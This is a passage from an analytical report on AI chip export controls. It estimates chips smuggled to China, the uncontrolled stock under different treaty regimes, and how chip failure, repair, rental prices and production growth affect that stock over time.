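Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, both near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Including those imports raises the example total to about 146,000.

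For 2025, when fewer reporters counted dealers, Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200 dealers. It also allows for much larger dealers during the H20 ban, because the Financial Times described one that sold nearly $400 million in chips. Multiplying the number of dealers by the sales per dealer, both uncertain, produces an even wider range, so the resale estimate runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e, with a median of about 700,000.

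### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, taking a weighted average of one draw from each. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments list specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both estimates include a small chance of very large totals, which pull the averages up.

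Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The combined range therefore starts at 290,000, above the low end of either estimate alone. This narrowing is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. But the estimates share some evidence, since five small cases appear in both and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw for sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, particularly at the low end.

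### Why the estimates differ more in H100e than in chips

CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 by simulating two kinds of supplier: shell companies that resell small batches, and cloud companies that serve as fronts and buy in bulk. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS calculated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

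ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compares its own medians with the other two:

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk: chips | CNAS and ChinaTalk: H100e | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

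The rows for single years do not add up exactly to the totals because medians of uncertain quantities cannot simply be added.

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because it assumes that smugglers moved faster models. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The Financial Times had described the Blackwell B200 as the most sought-after smuggled chip, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that B200s were diverted from April 2025.

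Chip counts can mislead because chip models differ in computing power. In a Florida case, prosecutors say two men used a fake real estate company to send 400 A100s to China. Epoch AI converts these to 126 H100 equivalents (H100e), while 400 B200s would be about 1,000 H100e.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI also took most of its assumptions about dealers in 2024 from CNAS. The best separate check is Epoch AI's diversion count, whose median of 530,000 H100e falls between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's combined figure.

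### Cases and purchases that came to light later

Prosecutors have brought more cases since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 1,040 chips, or 2,600 H100e.

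In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). At the average price Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case, those servers would contain about 17,000 H100e, which would make this the third-largest known case. If the shipments took place before 2026, the two new cases would together add about 7% to Epoch AI's count of known diversion.

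Records of purchases by public institutions cover far fewer chips, but they show more directly where the chips end up. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. The buyers were in six cities, and resellers often supplied the chips as part of larger orders.

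Only one of the four examples that C4ADS publishes is an awarded contract for named AI chips. That contract covers four A100s for a state telecommunications institute. The other examples are a tender not yet awarded, a contract for networking and server equipment, and a contract for a facial recognition server with no chip specified. Such contracts cannot show the size of the trade, since most buyers do not publish theirs, but they suggest that some smuggled chips are scattered in very small groups. Four A100s amount to about 1.3 H100e, far below the 16 H100e at which the draft treaty written for MIRI would require a declaration.

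None of these sources gives a total for 2026, and Epoch AI considers the outlook unclear. It notes that smuggling may fall because several large operations were recently disrupted, and that US rules have formally loosened, though the effect on lawful deliveries is uncertain. If smugglers matched their estimated 2025 volume of 480,000 H100e in 2026, the cumulative total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of the year.

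There is much less evidence of AI chips being smuggled to countries other than China. Russia still obtains American chips despite US controls, and a Ukrainian agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. But Gerut's account of that trade mainly covers cheap, ordinary chips such as microcontrollers, and gives no count of AI chips to add to a world total.

### The starting stock outside three regimes

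With the smuggling estimates, we can attempt a rough estimate of S₀, the uncontrolled stock on the day a regime begins. The table uses the stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e worldwide, and compares three regimes with different members. The US-led regime includes American allies and most countries with large data centers, but not China. The US-China regime adds China, and the near-universal regime adds almost every other country. The table's figures are in thousands of H100e.

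| Group of chips | US-led | US-China | Near-universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful chips in China | 1,370 | 70 (guess) | 70 (guess) |
| Smuggled chips in China | 660 | 330 (guess) | 170 (guess) |
| Chips in other non-member states | 360 (guess) | 360 (guess) | 40 (guess) |
| Undeclared chips in members other than China | 180 (guess) | 180 (guess) | 180 (guess) |
| Total | 2,570 | 940 | 460 |
| Share of world stock | 13% | 5% | 2% |

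Only the two cells without the word "guess" above the totals come from published estimates. The other cells assume the following:

- China would fail to declare 5% of its lawful chips.
- Half of the smuggled chips would stay hidden under a US-China agreement, and a quarter under a near-universal one, because countries along the smuggling routes could supply records.
- States other than China that stayed out would hold a tenth of the 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China, or about a hundredth under near-universal membership.
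- Owners in member states other than China would leave 1% of their chips undeclared.

The table leaves out gaming cards, which could add a large amount whichever countries are members. It also counts as controlled the chips that Chinese companies rent in member states.

Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval instead of 660,000 gives a US-led total of between 2.2 million and 3.5 million H100e. This uncertainty would matter less under a US-China agreement, because the Chinese government could reach smuggled chips that American investigators cannot. Many dealers advertise openly, so Chinese police could start with their sales records and trace the chips to their buyers.

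All of this depends on whether Beijing would enforce the agreement at home. If it handed over half of the smuggled chips but hid a quarter of its lawful ones instead of 5%, the US-China total would still rise from 940,000 to about 1.2 million H100e.

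## Failure records: how long the chips keep working

The estimates of S₀ describe the stock on a single day. How fast the floor falls afterwards depends on s(t), the fraction of chips still working t years later. Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that hardware failures had removed about 7% of the Nvidia computing power installed up to then, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. Those percentages are a poor guide to how fast a stock that nobody replenishes will shrink.

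### Why a growing stock hides its failures

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power had entered data centers each quarter. It then assumed, without counting broken chips, that chip lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The pessimistic version shortens the mean to three years.

Few of the chips were old enough for either assumption to matter much. Nvidia's total computing power was growing 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace 57% of the total is always less than a year old and 92% is less than three years old. By the time a chip fails after five years, the total has grown about 64-fold, so losing the chip barely reduces it. Sales totals that ignore failures, such as the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, are therefore probably close to correct.

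An uncontrolled stock that receives no new chips shrinks as its chips age. Under Epoch AI's central assumption, a batch of new chips would lose 9% of its chips within three years and half within five.

### Faults in training runs

Companies that train large models publish some of the best failure data, because one faulty chip can stop a job that uses thousands. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 2024 model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI attributes 268 of these to the chips. The chips ran for a total of about 2,400 chip-years, so there was about one fault per nine chip-years, or about 11% a year.

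Meta's newer data show fewer interruptions in a job on about 32,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 (assuming eight chips per server). Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 32% of the newer interruptions, or one per 30 chip-years. Part of the improvement came from removing malfunctioning chips more aggressively, so the chip-fault rate may miss some that operators had already removed. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many per server as in the 32,000-chip job.

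Most faults leave the chip usable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 chips in three months, or about four per chip, yet the system spent 97% of its time on useful training. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. Neither figure shows what share of chips died, because a reset would fix some of the remaining failures.

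A few bad chips can also account for most of the errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation at Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer. Its 848 A100 and A40 chips logged more than 63,000 errors, and a single chip produced about 60% of them. Only six chips, or 0.7%, had the uncorrectable memory errors that probably led staff to replace them. That is a loss of about 0.3% a year, but this rate leaves out chips replaced for other reasons, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time.

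Repair may not fully restore a machine's reliability. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of several thousand chips, says machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

Other estimates of the failure rate are higher than Delta's. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. If these are rates per server, with eight chips each, the rate per chip would be 3–7.5% a year if every failure was in a chip, and lower otherwise. The data scientist David Bader, quoted in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), says about 9% of AI chips fail each year.

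### Fleets that ran for six years or more

Training runs last weeks or months, so they show little about how chips age. The best public evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 chip-years of its records.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 chips installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error and another 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer, which together make up 22% of the chips. Failures peaked when the chips were about 3.5 years old. Both types of failure often led to replacement and were typical signs of failing resistors on the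 circuit board. Few of the chips installed from 2016 onwards failed, although they had less time to do so.

A manufacturing defect therefore probably caused much of the loss, rather than ordinary wear. Such a defect could disable a large part of an uncontrolled stock within a year or two, but a regime could not count on it, because the next chip model may not have one.

Epoch AI uses a much shorter chip life from Titan, a mean of 2.9 years between failures for each chip. At that rate, Titan would have about 6,400 failures a year, while Min and colleagues' data contain 4,220 over nearly seven years. Their data cover only two types of failure, and analysts keep only the first failure of each chip, as *SSH-Net* (2026) explains. The 2.9-year figure may therefore include many repeated or minor faults. Epoch AI's pessimistic case relies mainly on this figure, so its 27% loss is probably too high.

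An even shorter lifespan estimate has circulated widely since 2024. Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that an unnamed Google architect thinks data center chips last one to three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post, which quotes what appears to be a paid interview.

Operators' public statements suggest that the chips last longer. Goedecke cites Google's claim that some of its TPUs were still running at full utilization after eight years. In late 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that Nvidia chips shipped six years earlier were also still running at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which first shipped in 2020 (Fintool's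 *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026)).

These statements come from companies that benefit if customers think chips last, and they do not include the number of chips that failed. Amazon may have replaced individual chips inside its servers. Still, under Epoch AI's central assumption, half of the A100s from 2020 would have failed by 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of its fleet as intact and sold out.

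Owners often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Goedecke notes that Oak Ridge shut Titan down for this reason. A retired chip remains part of the installed base unless someone destroys it, and its next owner may be harder to find.

### Survival over three, five and ten years

There are two simple ways to turn these figures into a survival curve. If chips die at random, at a constant rate of one death per m chip-years, then

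s(t) = e^(−t/m).

If they wear out at around the same age, as Epoch AI assumes, then

s(t) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where μ is the mean lifespan, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies both formulas to chips that are new at the start. The last three rows use Epoch AI's standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Assumption | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
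|---|---|---|---|
| One death per 30 chip-years (recent Meta job) | 90% | 85% | 72% |
| One death per 9 chip-years (Llama 3) | 72% | 57% | 33% |
| Wear-out at a mean of 9 years | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Wear-out at a mean of 5 years | 91% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Wear-out at a mean of 3 years | 50% | 9% | under 0.1% |

The estimates in the first two rows count every recorded chip fault as a permanent failure, which overstates losses while the chips are young. They also assume that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which may understate losses later.

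A US-led regime without China would leave 2.57 million H100e uncontrolled at the start. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 1.8 million of these would still work after three years, 1.5 million after five and 850,000 after ten. If the chips instead wore out after five years on average, 2.3 million would still work after three years, 1.3 million after five and about 1,000 after ten.

The fleet evidence suggests that at least 70% of chips, and probably closer to 90%, survive the first three years. The ten-year figures are little more than guesses, because no public record covers a large fleet for that long. If wear-out causes most failures, chips would also fail sooner than the table shows, since some in the stock have already run for several years.

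There is even less evidence for some of the chips that matter most. None of these records covers Huawei's Ascend series, which supplies about half of the computing power China acquired lawfully, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too new to have a long record.

Even at the Llama 3 rate, chips would fail far more slowly than algorithms are thought to improve, so failures alone would not stop the effective floor from rising.

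### Repair without the manufacturer

A holder that Nvidia may not supply cannot have the company replace a dead chip, which is the simplest remedy. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under warranty, normally for three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the businesses that repair them instead.

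About a dozen small companies were repairing banned chips by July 2025, mostly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each and had a room for testing them in up to 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. The companies fixed fans, circuit boards and memory faults, and replaced broken parts. Industry sources said chips generally run for two to five years before they need a repair, which suggests that some estimates of a chip's lifespan describe the time to its first repair.

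If all twelve companies matched the average of these two, they could repair about 50,000 chips a year. At the Llama 3 rate, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock would develop about that many faults a year, and a reset would clear some of them. The other companies may be smaller, and they also serve owners who bought A100s lawfully before the ban. Even so, this much repair capacity could noticeably slow the decline of the smuggled stock.

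Nvidia says using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese owners disagree, but some parts are much harder to replace than others.

Memory is probably the hardest part to repair, because it sits in the same package as the processor and a repairer cannot swap it as easily as a fan. It also caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's recent job, more than any other component. Cui and colleagues explain that recent Nvidia chips can work around some damage by replacing up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spare ones, and that an A100 or H100 can also block off a bad section and keep using the rest. Once the spares run out, a repairer may need parts from another chip. Dead chips can supply these parts, which is a reason for a government buyback to accept them.

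Drives, cables, network switches and cooling equipment also fail, but many companies sell them, so a ban on AI chips would not cut off the supply of replacements.

Without new drivers and firmware (the software built into a device), a holder may be unable to fix known faults. Cui and colleagues found that a small control processor on Nvidia's chips was the most failure-prone hardware component, in part because of firmware bugs. Owners can avoid this problem by switching the processor off, as Amazon recommends. Losing updates could affect the chips' performance more than their lifespan. Kress credited Nvidia's CUDA software for the continued use of six-year-old chips. With only an old version of CUDA, new AI models might run badly or not at all.

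A holder cut off from new supplies must also take spares from its own stock. Cui and colleagues project from Delta's data that large jobs would need 5–20% more chips than they use at any one time, to cover for those out of service. The largest job the holder could run without interruption would therefore use fewer chips than the number estimated from the survival curve.

### Lighter use and storage

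Heat shortens a chip's life. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Min and colleagues found that chips near the bottom tended to last longer than those near the top. Goedecke reads a survival chart of the bottom section as showing that more than 95% of its chips survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and a little over 60% in the worst.

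Shilov's source also said that lower utilization would prolong a chip's life. If failures depended only on hours of use, running the chips half the time would halve the annual loss, and at the Llama 3 rate 57% would survive ten years instead of 33%. The real gain is probably smaller, because switching chips on and off repeatedly heats and cools them, which can loosen the contact between a chip and its board.

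Chips in storage avoid the heat of operation, so the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong should be close to new if they ever reach the mainland. Storage does not stop all aging, though. The resistors in Titan failed because the silver in them corroded, and corrosion can continue in a warehouse if the air is polluted or damp. There seem to be no public failure data on AI chips after years in storage.

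If stored chips keep well, a holder could delay the decline for years. Someone with 10,000 chips could run 7,000 and store the rest. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 780 of the running chips would fail each year, so the 3,000 spares would keep 7,000 chips running for almost four years.

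## Price and performance data: how fast old chips lose value and weight

An AI chip can lose its importance long before it breaks. It becomes economically obsolete when its work no longer pays for the electricity and building space it uses, and its owner may then switch it off. It becomes relatively obsolete when manufacturers add so many new chips that its share of the world's computing power shrinks, even if it keeps running. By late 2026, six-year-old Nvidia chips were losing importance only in the relative sense. They were still profitable to run, but the world's stock had more than doubled in a year.

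### What old chips earn

The hourly rents that cloud companies charge for AI chips are the best public evidence of what an old chip is worth. The A100 has the longest record. Amazon first offered it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Zeoli estimates that running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest is data center space. A six-year-old A100 therefore earns roughly three times what it costs to run.

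If rents keep falling by 18% a year, an A100's rent will stop covering its full running cost in five to seven years. It will fall below the cost of the electricity alone in 15 to 17 years, by which time most A100s will probably have failed.

H100 rental prices fell faster and then steadied. An index that combines short-term and contract prices dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025, and was still $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Advertised prices can be higher than what renters actually pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental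 Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Rental prices have held up less well for chips older than the A100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups advertised prices by chip age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older models fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are only a rough guide because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

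Cloud companies eventually retire chips. Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch, and Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight. Zeoli notes that chip failure was not the reason in either case.

Resale prices are much harder to find. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) calls the market for used AI chips thin and warns that shortages and gluts distort its prices. Owners seldom move a rack after installing it, and loan agreements bar the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Loans secured on AI chips usually run for three to five years, so more used chips may come up for sale as owners repay the loans.

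Rental income gives a rough idea of what such a chip should sell for. If it is in use 70% of the time, as Zeoli assumes, an A100 earns about $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs, and an H100 about $12,000. A buyer who expected the chip to last several more years could pay a multiple of its annual earnings.

### Gains per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI calculates that the computing power bought by an average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At late-2025 prices, the Blackwell GB300 offered 2.3 times as much rated speed per dollar as the H100, and about 3.6 times as much as the A100 had in 2023.

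The figure for Google's TPU v6e is higher still, at 5.9 times the H100's. But Epoch AI's price for the TPU is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin.

Newer chips are also more efficient. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, but the H100 is a little over three times as fast, so it does about 1.8 times as much work per watt. For newer equipment, the largest data centers provide a rough estimate of efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, which implies that computing power per watt rises by about 40% a year.

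### Why scarcity keeps old chips profitable

Old chips have not become worthless as quickly as such gains would suggest, and their rents show why. The table divides the hourly rent of three Nvidia chips by their rated speed, using Zeoli's range for the A100 and SemiAnalysis's spring 2026 index for the other two.

| Chip | Rated speed (H100e) | Rent per chip-hour | Rent per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
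| A100 | 0.315 | $1.02–1.58 | $3.24–5.02 |
| H100 | 1 | $2.82 | $2.82 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | $3.68 | $1.47 |

Renters pay two to three times as much per unit of rated speed for an A100 as for a B200. Few would pay that premium if they could get all the B200s they wanted. At the B200's rate of $1.47 per unit, an A100 would rent for about $0.46 an hour, barely above its running cost of $0.40, and the next generation of chips could push the rent below that cost.

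Part of the premium exists because many jobs are too small to need the newest hardware, not because chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis finds that H100s can still offer the best value for training, while the largest models run best on Blackwell racks. H100e figures may therefore understate what old chips can do in smaller jobs.

But new chips have been very hard to get. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, providers had rented out almost all their H100s, H200s and B200s, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand from coding agents and image and video generators, and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Those delays tightened supply further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units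 of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

Even a company that is short of electricity may gain little by replacing its A100s with H100s. One megawatt of chip power can run 2,500 A100s or about 1,430 H100s. At autumn 2026 rental prices, the H100s would bring in about 20% more income. At 70% use, that extra income would take around nine years to cover the purchase price of the H100s.

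The shortage may not last. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could weaken demand for older chips, according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). The article also reports that in August 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, expected supply to stay tight until at least the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year. Forecasts that new chips will weaken demand for older ones have a poor record. SemiAnalysis recalls that before late 2025 most of the industry expected Blackwell to drive H100 rents down sharply.

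### The dispute over depreciation

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life as a yearly charge called depreciation. A longer assumed life means a smaller charge and a higher reported profit. Microsoft and Alphabet have extended the assumed lives of some servers to between four and six years.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the largest technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years. He argues that each generation has a shorter useful life because Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, and estimates that these companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

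Duprey sees rising rents for some older chips as evidence against Burry. In August 2026 CoreWeave also signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Rajgopal is more cautious, because a chip can still work without earning enough to justify its price, and it may make sense for a company to replace chips that still have value.

Zeoli's worked example shows how both sides can be partly right. An H100 bought in late 2023 cost about $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns about $12,000 a year through its sixth year, it will have made half of its total earnings in the first two years. Charging $6,667 in depreciation every year therefore makes profits look too high early on and too low later, even if six years is the right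 lifespan.

Depreciation schedules matter less to a control regime than rental prices do. A company can keep running a chip for years after fully writing off its cost, so neither a three-year nor a six-year schedule indicates when the chip will go out of use.

### Holders who cannot buy new chips

A company compares an old chip with what else it could put in the same building. A state or group that cannot buy new chips has no such alternative, so it has reason to keep old ones running as long as their output is worth the electricity. If it already owns a building, it can ignore most of the $0.40 an hour that a commercial operator must cover. At Zeoli's figure of $0.05 per chip per hour, the electricity to run 10,000 A100s continuously would cost about $4.4 million a year. These chips would supply about 3,150 H100e, close to 200 times the declaration threshold in the draft treaty written for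 MIRI.

A government can also run chips at a loss. If it wants a model for its military or intelligence services, it doesn't need to recover the cost from customers, and subsidized or cheap electricity lowers that cost. The Chinese businesses that repair banned H100s and A100s show that owners will pay a good deal to keep restricted chips in use. So the commercial retirement age of seven to nine years is a lower limit for a holder outside the regime, whose chips are more likely to stop running because they break than because they cost too much to run.

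Research papers give some indication of how long an older chip stays useful. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects about 15,300 uses of the A100 in AI papers in 2026, almost the same as in 2025, and only about 9,800 for the H100 and H200 together. Yet the large clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain 11 times as many Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and GH200) as A100s. The index covers only part of the world's stock, and papers appear long after the work begins, but the A100's share of chips has clearly fallen far more than its usefulness. The V100, released three years before the A100, is now losing both share and usefulness, with its uses in papers down 34% in a year.

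### How growth dilutes a fixed stock

An old stock of chips loses its share of the world's computing power faster when the total grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but total capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026.

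Suppose 3% of the world's computing power is uncontrolled when a regime begins, which is about the share that smuggled chips had at the end of 2025. If no more chips escape and none fail, the share after t years is

3% ÷ gᵗ,

where g is the number of times the world total multiplies each year. If the total triples every year, the share falls to 1% after one year and about 0.3% after two. The table compares this with three other cases. In the third row, factories keep producing at the late-2026 pace but never expand, which adds almost as much computing power each year as existed at the start.

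| World production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total triples each year | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Total grows 2.6-fold each year | 1.2% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| Production stays at its current pace | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Production stops | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The first two rows may prove optimistic. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies may therefore have to borrow more to keep expanding at the same rate. Even if production stayed constant, the uncontrolled share would fall by two-thirds in two years.

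Leaks slow the decline more than a modest fall in growth does. If 1% of new chips escape control each year while the total triples, the uncontrolled share falls from 3% to 1.7% after one year and 1.2% after two, and it never drops below 1%. The problem is larger for a US-led regime without China, because China makes its own chips. Huawei's estimated output in 2025 was about 5% of what the world's chip designers sold that year. If Huawei kept that proportion, the uncontrolled share could not fall much below 5%, however quickly the older chips' share shrank.

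### What happens if production stops

A halt to chip production removes this dilution, and the uncontrolled share could rise. If members destroyed half of their declared chips to make a return to AI development harder, the hidden chips would make up 5.8% of the remaining total.

The number of hidden chips is the same in either case. Continued growth gives the members more computing power to offset the hidden chips, but also many more chips to guard. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, losing 0.3% of the chips made in the third year would double the hidden stock. If the agreement collapsed, every member would restart the race with far more chips than before.

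Participants disagreed about this trade-off in a debate over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Governments track chips and regulate very large data centers, and most AI progress comes from adding monitored computing power instead of from better algorithms.

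A common objection to a long halt is that the agreement will fail one day and the race will resume at full speed. One critic answered by asking why governments that could cooperate so closely would not dismantle the chip supply chain instead. They could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print the finest circuits, and disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild them. Without factories, nobody could resume the race quickly. The critic also thought governments could detect new chip factories more easily than they could restrain research on algorithms.

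Someone on the project's side replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the monitored data centers would be so much larger. If the world had stopped making chips, the same secret project might gain a decisive advantage. In the writer's scenario, it makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times better over a decade while the other governments are still negotiating, until it is a few years from automating AI research. The writer didn't think it was obvious which approach was better.

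This concern is partly justified. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would hold about 0.25% of the world's stock in late 2026. After three years of growth at the current rate, its share would fall to about 0.014%. Under a halt, it would stay at 0.25%, which is still small. The greater danger is that the other 99.75% would be idle or doing other work. The project would then compete only with other hidden projects, and its share of the computing power used to develop advanced AI could be close to 100%.

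Members could reduce that danger by keeping some monitored data centers ready to resume research if inspectors found a secret project. Full dismantling would give up some of this protection, but it would also make members less able to race each other. The choice therefore depends on whether a hidden project or the collapse of the agreement is more likely.

Other participants saw risks in letting the supply of chips grow. One objected to another of the project's scenarios, a longer shutdown in which chip factories may still expand slowly. This participant argued that developers would have many more chips at the end of the shutdown than at the start, so AI could then advance faster than if the pause had never happened. Another preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily while allowing research on algorithms to continue, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

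One reader also questioned how weak a hidden project would be, even under Plan A. The scenario starts the pause only about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, and the reader asked why that last year of work should take more than a decade in the branch with a secret Chinese project. The project's small share of world computing power doesn't by itself explain the delay, because finishing the work takes a certain amount of computing power, however much rivals have.

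### Whether controls come too late

A broader objection to all chip controls, in its 2025 form, depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is only a year or two away, the chips that will produce it are already in place, and new factories or export rules cannot change who has them. If it is more than a decade away, China will have time to build its own chip industry. In the years between, buyers will smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries. On this view, governments should worry less about who holds the chips and more about who makes good use of AI.

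Erich Grunewald, who has studied Chinese chip production, replied that different controls take effect at different speeds. By his estimate, a change to chip export rules in 2025 could affect Chinese AI models by 2027, while a change to the rules on chipmaking equipment would take until around 2030. At the time, forecasters known for expecting rapid progress expected AI that could outperform the best human programmers to arrive around 2029 or the early 2030s. Chip export rules could therefore matter even if those forecasts were right.

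Grunewald also argued that controls on equipment could limit China's computing power well into the 2030s, and perhaps into the 2040s. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and he expected it to lack its own for at least another five years. Older machines can make decent AI chips, but in smaller numbers and at a higher cost. China's main lithography company had almost no market share 23 years after its founding.

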